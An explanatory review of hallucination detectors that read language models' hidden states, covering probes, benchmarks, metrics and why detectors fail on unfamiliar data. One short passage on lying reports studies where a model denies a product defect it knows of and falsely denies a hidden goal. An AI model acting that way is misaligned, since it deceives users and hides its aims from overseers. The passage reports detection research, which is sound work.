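# Hallucination detectors that read a language model's hidden states, and why they fail on unfamiliar data

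## Hallucinations, hidden states and probes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting one small piece at a time. The text is usually fluent, but it sometimes states something false or adds a detail missing from the document being summarized. Researchers call such output hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score that should be high if the answer contains a hallucination and low otherwise. Many detectors use only the text, for instance by looking up its claims with a search engine. A representation-based detector instead uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes to produce its output.

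Detectors of this kind often do well on one dataset but no better than guessing on another. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple detector, on the activations of LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta. They used training data from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers that people had checked against source texts. On RAGTruth the probe reached an AUROC of 0.80, meaning it ranked a hallucinated answer above a correct one in about four out of five random pairs. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the same probe scored 0.51, where 0.50 is chance. Both tests used the same language model and gave it a source text to answer from.

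### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers have no agreed definition of hallucination. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 frameworks for the concept and adopts a very broad definition that includes any error by a model, even biased answers and failures of common sense. Surveys tend to use narrower definitions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides hallucinations into conflicts with world knowledge ("factuality") and departures from the prompt or source ("faithfulness"). Most research on detectors fits a working definition that combines the two, in which a hallucination is output that is factually wrong or that a supplied source text does not support.

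Sometimes a sentence both contradicts its source and is false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article which reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary which claims that the regulator rejected it. But one kind of error often occurs without the other, and lying is different from both.

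The first example is a plain factual error. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and it answered that you may develop arthritis. This is a popular misconception, and *TruthfulQA* attributes such answers to falsehoods that are common in the model's training text. A detector that compares answers with a source document cannot catch this error, because there is no document. A lie detector may well miss it too, since nothing suggests that GPT-3 represented the claim as false.

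A model describing a restaurant from a data sheet might write that the restaurant takes credit cards, although the sheet never mentions payment. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had annotators mark such statements as hallucinations even if they might be true, with an extra tag for the possibly true ones. A detector of false statements should not flag such a statement if it is true. Conversely, *Lynx* (2024), the paper that introduced the HaluBench benchmark, counts a wrong answer as faithful if it agrees with the supplied text. If the model repeats a mistake from the text, a perfect detector of factual errors would flag the answer, but a perfect detector of unsupported statements would not.

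To lie, a model has to output something that it represents as false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) restricts the term to questions whose true answer the model knows, and one of its test settings casts the model as a salesperson who must sell a product at any cost. If the instructions to such a model list a defect and the model tells a customer that there is none, it isn't missing any knowledge, so a detector of ignorance or doubt has nothing to detect. Conversely, a lie detector can miss false statements that the model believes. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a probe caught 94% of a model's false denials of a hidden goal, but at the same false-alarm rate it caught only 2% of such denials in a setting where the model seemed to believe them.

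Every detection score therefore depends on how the dataset's labels define a hallucination. This matters for the drop from 0.80 to 0.51, because the RAGTruth labels mark statements that the source does not support, while the SQuAD labels mark answers that disagree with a reference answer. The two definitions will usually give the same label when the reference answer comes from the paragraph, but an extra detail that is true and unsupported could count against an answer in RAGTruth but not in SQuAD.

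### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. LLaMA-2 7B has 32 layers, and its lists are 4,096 numbers long. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from earlier tokens, and then a small neural network called an MLP transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

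A hidden state is the list of numbers (a vector) for one token at one layer. Orgad and colleagues write it as $h_{l,t}$, where $l$ is the layer and $t$ the token. A 100-token answer from LLaMA-2 7B produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, so anyone building a detector has to choose which to use. Dubanowska and colleagues took the last token of the answer and fitted two probes at each layer, one on the activations before the attention step and one on those before the MLP. The last token is a natural choice because attention doesn't use later tokens, so a hidden state in the middle of an answer cannot reflect the words that come after it.

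A model computes hidden states for any text it processes, including text it did not write, so researchers can collect examples in two ways. They can let the model write its own answers and have someone label them afterwards (generated answers), or they can give it a mix of correct and false answers and record its hidden states as it processes them (supplied answers). Supplied answers are convenient because their labels exist before the experiment begins. However, the model might never have written those answers itself, and its hidden states while processing someone else's mistake may not resemble its hidden states while making its own.

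### How a linear probe works

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a label. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. It multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a weight, adds the products together with a constant $b$, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function:

$$p(\text{hallucination}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

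Here $w$ is the list of weights and $w \cdot h$ is the weighted sum. In a toy case with only two numbers, let $h = (1.2,\ 0.4)$, $w = (2,\ -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The total is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of about 0.82. A real probe on LLaMA-2 7B does the same with 4,096 weights. Geometrically, $w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the score. A direction that separates true from false, or correct from incorrect, is called a truth direction.

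The weights come from labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues describe the procedure for generated answers. They put a question to the model, such as one from the trivia collection that Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, assembled from quiz websites, and let the model answer freely. They compare the answer with the reference answer, by an automatic rule or with the help of another language model, and record whether it is right. Refusals to answer drop out. After many questions, each answer has a hidden state $h_i$ and a label $y_i$. (Orgad and colleagues use 1 for a correct answer; with the formula above it is simpler to let 1 stand for a hallucination.) Logistic regression then chooses the $w$ and $b$ that make this sum as small as possible:

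$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\right]$$

The sum is a penalty for bad predictions, and it is largest for confident mistakes. If the answer is correct, a predicted hallucination probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.92, and a probability of 0.99 gives 4.6.

Probes can memorize their training answers because they have many weights and few examples. RAGTruth has 15,090 training answers, according to *LUMINA* (2025), but six different models wrote them, which leaves 2,515 per model. A linear probe with 4,096 weights can generally fit any labelling of 2,515 examples perfectly, even a random one. Researchers therefore often add a penalty for large weights, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) do in *PARALLAX* when comparing 22 detection methods. They also test the probe on answers that it did not see in training. This guards against memorization but doesn't stop the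 probe from relying on patterns specific to the dataset, because the test answers normally come from the same collection, with the same kinds of question, prompt format and labellers.

### Counting pairs: the AUROC

Nearly all studies of these detectors report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots a detector's hit rate against its false-alarm rate as the alarm threshold changes. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one.

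Suppose a detector gives three hallucinated answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct answers scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct answers, and the ones at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than two. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a pair.

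AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks examples, so it is not affected by how common hallucinations are. Accuracy is affected, and can be very misleading as a result. When LLaMA-2 7B described businesses for RAGTruth, 888 of its 1,033 descriptions contained a hallucination. A detector that flagged every description would be 86% accurate, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because all its scores would be tied.

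However, AUROC does not show where to set the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches two of the three hallucinations and wrongly flags one correct answer. If another dataset pushed all six scores above 0.5 without changing their order, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but the same threshold would flag every answer. A good AUROC on new data therefore shows that the detector still tends to score hallucinations above correct answers, but not that it would work with its existing threshold.

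### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in research on transfer, which is how well a detector performs on data not used to train or tune it. They differ in who wrote the answers and who decided which were hallucinated.

RAGTruth is the most natural of these datasets. Niu and colleagues gave six models ordinary prompts for question answering, news summaries and business descriptions. They collected 17,790 answers and had two people read each one and mark the hallucinated words. The two readers agreed on whether an answer contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time, but agreed on the exact words only 78.8% of the time. By their labels, 43% of all answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 69% for business descriptions and around 30% for each of the other two tasks.

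SQuAD and TriviaQA contain questions with reference answers but no hallucinations, so each study has to generate model answers and label them itself. Dubanowska and colleagues used another model, LLaMA-3 70B, to label the answers for SQuAD. They cite the version from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which added more than 50,000 questions whose accompanying paragraph contains a tempting wrong answer but no correct one. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the tempting wrong answer.

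*HaluEval* is at the artificial end. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) told ChatGPT to write plausible wrong answers. For a question about which highway gives access to a certain road in Kentucky, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60, and ChatGPT's false answer was U.S. Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote candidates in two ways and then selected the more convincing one. This produced 30,000 answers that needed no labelling because they were false by design. A separate part of HaluEval contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, and human labellers found hallucinations in 19.5% of them.

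| Benchmark | Task | Who wrote the answers | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Questions about supplied passages; business descriptions from structured data; news summaries | Six language models | Two people per answer |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia paragraphs | The model under test | Each study; LLaMA-3 70B in Dubanowska and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | 817 questions that invite misconceptions | The benchmark's authors, both true and false versions | The same authors |
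| HaluEval | Questions, dialogue, summaries; also general requests | ChatGPT, mostly on instruction to be wrong | True by design of the prompt; three people per reply for general requests |
| HaluBench | Questions about supplied texts, including finance and medicine | Mostly people (correct) and GPT-4o or ChatGPT (false) | Mostly by design; people checked a sample of 200 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | The model under test | Each study, against the quiz sites' answers |

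Scores on HaluBench are mainly evidence about supplied answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify HaluBench as a benchmark of freely generated answers and get some of their best results on it. According to the benchmark's own paper, GPT-4o produced the false answers for four of the six sources by minimally editing correct ones, and a fifth source is HaluEval. Only the 900 answers from RAGTruth, about 6% of the total, were written by a model without instructions to get something wrong.

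### Why read hidden states at all

The main attraction of probes is that they need little extra computation. A model already computes hidden states when it writes an answer, and if the answer came from elsewhere, a single forward pass (one run of the text through the model) is enough to get them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that computing hidden states took 9.6 milliseconds per prompt, averaged over many prompts, and that a probe on one layer added 111 milliseconds. A common alternative samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. The version in their comparison needs ten extra runs of the model for each prompt. A probe also doesn't need a search engine or a second model as judge, which matters when the facts are private or too obscure to look up. Probes can also work while an answer is still being written. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in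 Long-Form Generation* (2025) trains probes that flag individual names and other entities in long answers.

Some evidence also suggests that hidden states contain information that the output doesn't show. The simplest detector would use the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found these almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.54 on TruthfulQA and 0.51 on RAGTruth. Orgad and colleagues got better results from output scores. On TriviaQA, with the open model Mistral-7b-instruct, the best of these scores had an AUROC of 0.75, but a probe on the hidden states at the same words reached 0.85. The probe was trained and tested on TriviaQA, so the comparison doesn't show whether the additional information is about hallucination in general or specific to that dataset.

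A company can read the hidden states of its own models, and anyone can read those of open models, but a customer who receives only text cannot. Training a probe also requires labelled answers. Niu and colleagues paid annotators $25 an hour and had each of nearly 18,000 answers read twice. This is affordable if the resulting probe also works on questions and documents that nobody has labelled. If each new use needs its own labelled collection, the cost of annotation cancels most of the savings in computation. For a general-purpose chatbot, developers cannot collect the right examples in advance because users may ask about anything.

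## How the detectors compute a score

A representation-based detector turns millions of activations into one score per answer. The most common way is to train a probe on labelled answers. Other methods replace those labels with a substitute that is easier to obtain, or calculate a quantity that their designers expect to rise when a model hallucinates.

### SAPLMA and plain linear probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what follows it. For example, a likely continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" is that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about other planets. If so, the hidden state at the end of a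 sentence should contain information about its truth that a classifier could extract.

One detector was developed with 6,084 short true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, the true sentences were filled in from a table, and the false ones used a value from another row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Each sentence was fed to a language model, and the hidden state of the final token was recorded at one layer. From these hidden states, a small neural network with three hidden layers (of 256, 128 and 64 units) learned to output the probability that a sentence was true. A low probability counts as a sign of hallucination.

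Azaria and Mitchell always trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With LLaMA-2 7B, its accuracy at the best layer averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Guessing would give 50%. With OPT-6.7b, an older open model from Meta, the average was 71%. They also trained the same network on sentence representations from BERT, an earlier language model, and got only 54%, so general features of the wording don't seem to explain the result.

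These sentences were all supplied to the model, but Azaria and Mitchell also had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. The best AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 64%, partly because the network rated about 70% of the sentences as true when fewer than half were. Azaria and Mitchell used some of the new sentences to choose a higher threshold, 0.88, which raised accuracy to 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th of 32, and they had no good explanation for this.

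A plain linear probe works the same way but without the three hidden layers. Later papers do not always distinguish the two. In their comparison, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use the name "SAPLMA" for a logistic regression on one layer, while Dubanowska and colleagues list SAPLMA and logistic regression as separate detectors.

### Which layer and which token

With both kinds of probe, researchers must choose which layer and token to read. SAPLMA uses the last token, but Orgad and colleagues found that this is often a poor choice for answers that a model writes freely. They trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token, and the probes performed best at what they call the exact answer tokens. These are the tokens that, if edited, would change whether the answer is correct. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer tokens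 are those that spell "Hartford".

With Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, a probe had an AUROC of 0.71 at the last token of the answer and 0.85 at the last of the exact answer tokens. A probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, scored 0.76. That probe cannot depend on the answer, so it presumably reflects how well the model can handle the question. The benefit of using the exact answer tokens varied a lot. On a set of math problems, the same model's score rose from 0.74 to 0.92, but for Llama-3-8b-instruct on TriviaQA it rose only from 0.81 to 0.83.

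To use this finding, a detector first has to locate the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues used a language model to find it, with a few worked examples in the prompt. This step adds some computation, and it suits questions with one short answer better than summaries, which may contain a dozen separate claims.

The best layers usually lie in the middle of the network or somewhat later. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found that detection performance peaked at layers 13 to 18 of 32 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and at layers 19 to 25 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, excluding a set of artificial test sentences. Azaria and Mitchell had expected something like this, because early layers probably deal with simpler properties of the text and the last ones concentrate on the next token. Finding the best layer requires labelled answers,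 so if the layer was chosen on the test dataset, that dataset's labels have already helped shape the detector.

### Probes that predict semantic entropy

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) keeps the linear probe but trains it to predict how much a model's answers to the same question would vary in meaning. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France should answer Paris every time, while one that hasn't might answer Naples, Rome and Berlin on repeated attempts.

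Semantic entropy measures this variation. The first step is to sample several answers, usually ten, and sort them into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a separate language model decides. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

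Suppose seven of ten answers mean Paris, two mean Rome and one means Berlin. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings.

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model write one ordinary answer and stored a hidden state from it. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the semantic entropy of those ten. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at the threshold that made the entropy values within each group as close together as possible. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict a question's group from the stored hidden state. The trained probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer, with no extra sampling. They also trained a version on the hidden state at the last token of the question, which gives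 a score before the model starts to answer.

The training questions don't need reference answers, because nobody has to judge whether the model's answers are correct. Kossen and colleagues also argue that semantic entropy should be easier to find in hidden states than correctness, because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts. But the label limits how well the probe can detect errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, and training pushes the probe to give that answer a low score. The probes also performed worse than detectors that sample the answers, though those detectors take about ten times as much computation to run.

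### ReDeEP: the source text against stored knowledge

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The model can still contradict a document that has the right answer. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) suggest that this happens when the model makes too little use of the document and adds too much of what it memorized in training. Their detector scores each of these separately.

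The external context score measures use of the document. Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it passes on. For one answer token and one head, ReDeEP picks out the 10% of document tokens with the largest weights and averages their hidden states from the last layer into a vector $e$. It then compares $e$ with the answer token's own last-layer hidden state $x$ by cosine similarity:

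$$E = \frac{e \cdot x}{\|e\|\,\|x\|}$$

The result is close to 1 if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Sun and colleagues interpret a high value as a sign that the model attended to part of the document and kept its content while writing.

The parametric knowledge score is about the MLPs, which earlier research suggests store much of what a model learned in training. To measure how much an MLP adds, ReDeEP takes the hidden states just before and just after it and applies the model's final step to both, as if the network ended there. This gives two sets of next-token probabilities, $q$ and $q'$. ReDeEP then computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

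$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{m_v} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q'_v \log\frac{q'_v}{m_v}, \qquad m_v = \frac{q_v + q'_v}{2}$$

Here $v$ runs over all possible tokens. If a vocabulary had only two words, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 before the MLP and 0.9 and 0.1 after it, the divergence would be about 0.10. The divergence is 0 when the MLP leaves the probabilities unchanged, and its maximum is about 0.69.

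ReDeEP multiplies the knowledge scores of selected MLPs by one positive coefficient and the context scores of selected attention heads by another, subtracts the second result from the first, and averages the difference over the answer. It has far fewer parameters to fit than a probe with thousands of weights, but it still depends on labelled data. Sun and colleagues chose heads that tend to copy text, and MLPs in the later layers whose scores correlated with the hallucination labels in RAGTruth's training data.

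The data fit their account on average. In LLaMA-2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores for faithful answers than for hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues also disturbed the copying heads and amplified the chosen MLPs. Each change affected the model's probabilities for faithful answers more than the same change elsewhere in the network. This is good evidence that these parts matter for writing a faithful answer, but it doesn't show that most hallucinations start there. Sun and colleagues also describe the two scores as approximate.

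A second version of ReDeEP works on passages instead of tokens and usually performs better. It uses attention to match each passage of the answer with a passage of the document, then compares the two with a separate embedding model, which turns text into vectors. Half of this version's score therefore comes from a comparison made outside the language model.

### INSIDE and HaloScope: few labels or none

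Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, start from the same idea as semantic entropy, that a model's answers vary more when it doesn't know the answer. They measure the variation directly in the hidden states, with no groups of answers and no training. The model answers a question ten times, and each answer contributes the hidden state of its last token at the middle layer. From these ten vectors INSIDE computes a 10-by-10 covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how similar each answer's vector is to every other. The score, called EigenScore, is

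$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $\alpha I$ is a small correction that keeps the determinant above zero, and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the corrected matrix. The eigenvalues describe how far the vectors spread out in different directions. If two answers have nearly the same vector, with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01 before the correction, and their average logarithm is −1.96. If the vectors are unrelated, both eigenvalues are 1 and the score is 0. Higher scores therefore mean more varied answers.

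Like semantic entropy, EigenScore works poorly when a model repeats one wrong answer. Chen and colleagues try to reduce this problem by clipping extreme activations in the second-to-last layer while the model writes. They set each unit's limits to clip the highest and lowest 0.2% of its recent values. They hope this will make the model less overconfident and its answers more varied when it is wrong.

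The method also needs answers that the model wrote itself. In Aiersilan's experiments, which used supplied answers, EigenScore stayed between 0.43 and 0.53 on every dataset. This result was almost inevitable because INSIDE samples new answers from the question alone, so a correct and a false answer to the same question get the same score, apart from random variation. Aiersilan therefore attributes the result to the test setup rather than the method. Implementations also differ. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for comparing detectors, computes EigenScore from the last layer and averages over all the tokens in an answer, whereas Chen and colleagues used one token from the middle layer.

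Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, use a collection of unlabelled answers, such as the ones a chatbot produces every day. They represent each answer by the hidden state of its last token and subtract the average over the whole collection to get a vector $f_i$. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ along which these vectors vary most, with a number $\sigma_j$ for the amount of variation along each. Every answer gets the score

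$$\zeta_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j\,(f_i \cdot v_j)^2$$

which is large if the answer lies far from the average along the top $k$ directions. HaloScope treats answers above a threshold as hallucinations and the rest as truthful, and trains a small neural network on these provisional labels. Only the network is needed to score new answers.

This works if hallucinated answers are a minority and lie further out than truthful ones. But the decomposition finds the main variation in the answers, which could just as well come from their topic or length as from their truthfulness. To guard against this, Du and colleagues use 100 labelled question-answer pairs to choose the layer, the threshold and $k$. HaloScope then reached an AUROC of 0.79 on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2 7B, close to the 0.81 of a classifier trained on real labels. Both figures are for new questions from the same dataset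 as the training answers.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report a much lower 0.51 for HaloScope on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B. But the version they describe scores a hidden state by how badly the top directions reconstruct it, and they don't mention provisional labels or a trained network. The low score may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

The individual numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret, since each may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. It learns to do this by reconstructing the original hidden state from the list, using a large amount of ordinary text and no hallucination labels. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or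 a kind of phrase.

*HalluSAE* (2026) uses about 131,000 such features and links individual ones to types of error, such as shifted numbers and confused names. It argues that sparse features separate concepts that a normal hidden state mixes together, and should therefore work better when the subject changes. Unlike a list of 4,096 weights, they also give a user some idea of why the detector flagged an answer.

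*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a detector called RAGLens that works in three steps. It first takes the highest value that each feature reaches anywhere in the answer. If a feature is active on a single token of a 100-token answer, an average would shrink it to a hundredth of its size, but the maximum preserves it. RAGLens then ranks the features by mutual information, which measures how much a feature's value reveals about the hallucination label, and keeps only the top ones. Finally, it fits a generalized additive model. This resembles a linear probe, except that each feature contributes through its own curve instead of a fixed weight:

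$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_i g_i(z_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the highest value of feature $i$, $g_i$ is its curve and $p$ is the probability of a hallucination. Because the contributions are added together, a user can see how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The last two steps need labelled answers, so RAGLens is a supervised detector even though its autoencoder is trained without labels.

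The approach assumes that the autoencoder has separate features for whatever distinguishes hallucinations. An autoencoder never reconstructs a hidden state perfectly, and the detector cannot use any information lost in the process.

### CLAP and the two methods named DRIFT

The best layer differs between models and datasets, so a detector could also use several layers at once. CLAP, the detector in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025), takes the hidden states of the answer's last token from all the layers. It shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers and arranges the results in layer order, like words in a sentence. A tiny transformer, the same type of network as the language model, processes this sequence and learns which layers to give weight to. It collects the result in one extra vector, which a linear classifier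 turns into a score.

CLAP needs labelled answers. Suresh and colleagues also trained a version on several sampled answers to each question, some right and some wrong. This should teach the detector to tell right answers from wrong ones. A detector trained on only one answer per question could do well just by recognizing hard questions.

Two unrelated methods from 2026 are called DRIFT. The one by Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) uses a single intermediate layer instead of combining several. The theory is that the model's confidence is easier to find there than in the last layers, which discard information not needed to predict the next token. One version gives an MLP a single vector that summarizes the tokens, and another uses a small transformer to process the hidden states of all the tokens. The detector has between 3 and 37 million parameters. GPT-4o supplied the training labels by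 comparing each answer with a reference.

By default, this DRIFT uses only the question's tokens, so it can run while the model is still writing, and a system could immediately pass a risky question to a stronger model. The score predicts whether the model can answer the question, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score. Adding the answer's tokens improved the AUROC in every test, for example from 0.87 to 0.94 for Qwen-2.5-7B on TriviaQA.

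Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT combines hidden states from four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. At each layer, it averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens. For each of the six pairs of layers, it subtracts one average from the other and also computes the cosine similarity and distance between them. It then feeds the differences, similarities and distances to a logistic regression. For Llama-3.3-70B, whose hidden states have 8,192 numbers, this makes 49,164 inputs. The assumption is that the way a representation changes between layers reveals more than its value at any one layer.

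The differences between hidden states add little that a linear probe could not already use. A weighted sum of these differences is also a weighted sum of the hidden states, so a logistic regression on the four averaged hidden states could produce the same total. Only the six similarities and six distances give the regression new information. The differences could still make good weights easier to learn from few examples.

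### What the added complexity buys

Several recent studies compare simple and elaborate detectors on new answers from the dataset the detectors were trained on. In one, Aiersilan gave a linear probe and a small neural network the same hidden states, for three models and four datasets. The linear probe scored between 0.90 and 1.00, and the network never beat it by more than 0.01. Each test set had only about 80 answers, so a difference that small is not meaningful. The answers were supplied to the models, and many of the probe's scores were so close to 1 that the network had little room to improve on them.

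The answers in RAGTruth came from models working normally, and they are much harder to classify. Dubanowska and colleagues tested five detectors on them with LLaMA-2 7B:

| Detector (AUROC on RAGTruth) | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
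| SAPLMA | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

(A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.) Logistic regression has the highest score or comes within 0.02 of it in every column. The sparse features help slightly with questions but not with the other tasks, and ReDeEP ranks the business descriptions worse than chance. Scores in the last column are higher than the others partly because hallucinations are far more common in business descriptions, so a detector can raise its score just by telling the tasks apart. The scores for single tasks are a better guide, and none is above 0.71.

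CLAP does only slightly better than a linear probe. Suresh and colleagues found average gains of 0.1 to 2.5 AUROC points (out of 100) across three datasets, depending on the language model. Their linear probe used only the last layer, which is seldom the best one, so some of the gain may come from CLAP's access to the middle layers. A linear probe on a well-chosen layer could get that part of the gain too.

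Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested more directly whether their detector, DRIFT, needs its differences between layers. They compared it with a logistic regression on a single layer's hidden states (their version of SAPLMA) and another on the hidden states of three layers joined end to end. Averaged over twelve language models, DRIFT scored 0.67 on TruthfulQA, the single-layer regression 0.71 and the three-layer regression 0.72. The single-layer regression beat DRIFT on TruthfulQA for eleven of the twelve models. On HaluBench, all three detectors averaged 0.88.

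The other DRIFT has some of the highest scores on generated answers, but Bhatnagar and colleagues compare it mainly with HaloScope and semantic entropy, which don't train on correctness labels. DRIFT trains on thousands of them. Without a comparison to a linear probe trained on the same labels, we can't tell how much of DRIFT's lead comes from its larger network.

The choice of token mattered more than any of these changes to the classifier. Orgad and colleagues gained 14 points on TriviaQA and 18 points on math problems by moving a linear probe from the last token to the exact answer. A more powerful classifier cannot recover information that is missing from the hidden states it receives.

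The data matter at least as much. In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests on RAGTruth with Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT, the single layer and the joined layers all scored about 0.47, slightly below chance, even though they were trained on other answers from RAGTruth. Dubanowska and colleagues got 0.80 on the same benchmark with logistic regression. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 answers, written by other models, while Dubanowska and colleagues had about 2,500 training answers available from the model they were probing. Neither paper tests which of these differences explains the gap, but the classifier cannot be the main reason, because both results came from logistic regression.

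## What counts as out of distribution and how failure is measured

An answer is out of distribution for a detector when it differs systematically from the answers the detector was trained on. This definition is loose, and papers use the term for changes in the subject, the task or who wrote the answers. Most experiments make several of these changes at once.

### Six kinds of shift

The mildest shift is a new topic. When Azaria and Mitchell trained SAPLMA on five topics and tested it on the sixth, little changed except the subject matter, because most sentences still came from the same kinds of tables and templates. Few other experiments isolate the topic this well. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) moved detectors between six fields, including law, finance and computer code, but the task changed along with the topic. The legal questions were about the right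 holding in a court case, the financial ones about the sentiment of a sentence, and the code ones about whether a program has a security flaw.

Researchers can use RAGTruth to change the task while holding most other things fixed, because the same models wrote all its answers and annotators marked every answer for unsupported statements. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's answers to questions. It scored 0.53 on the model's news summaries, compared with 0.60 for the same kind of probe trained on summaries.

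Moving a detector to a new dataset for the same task does not always lower its score. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) trained a detector on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and tested it on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. It scored 0.72, slightly higher than a detector trained on NQ-Open (0.70). But *Grounding Probes* (2026) found that probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's. Both tasks are called summarization, but ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false summaries on instruction, so the writer and the source of the labels changed too.

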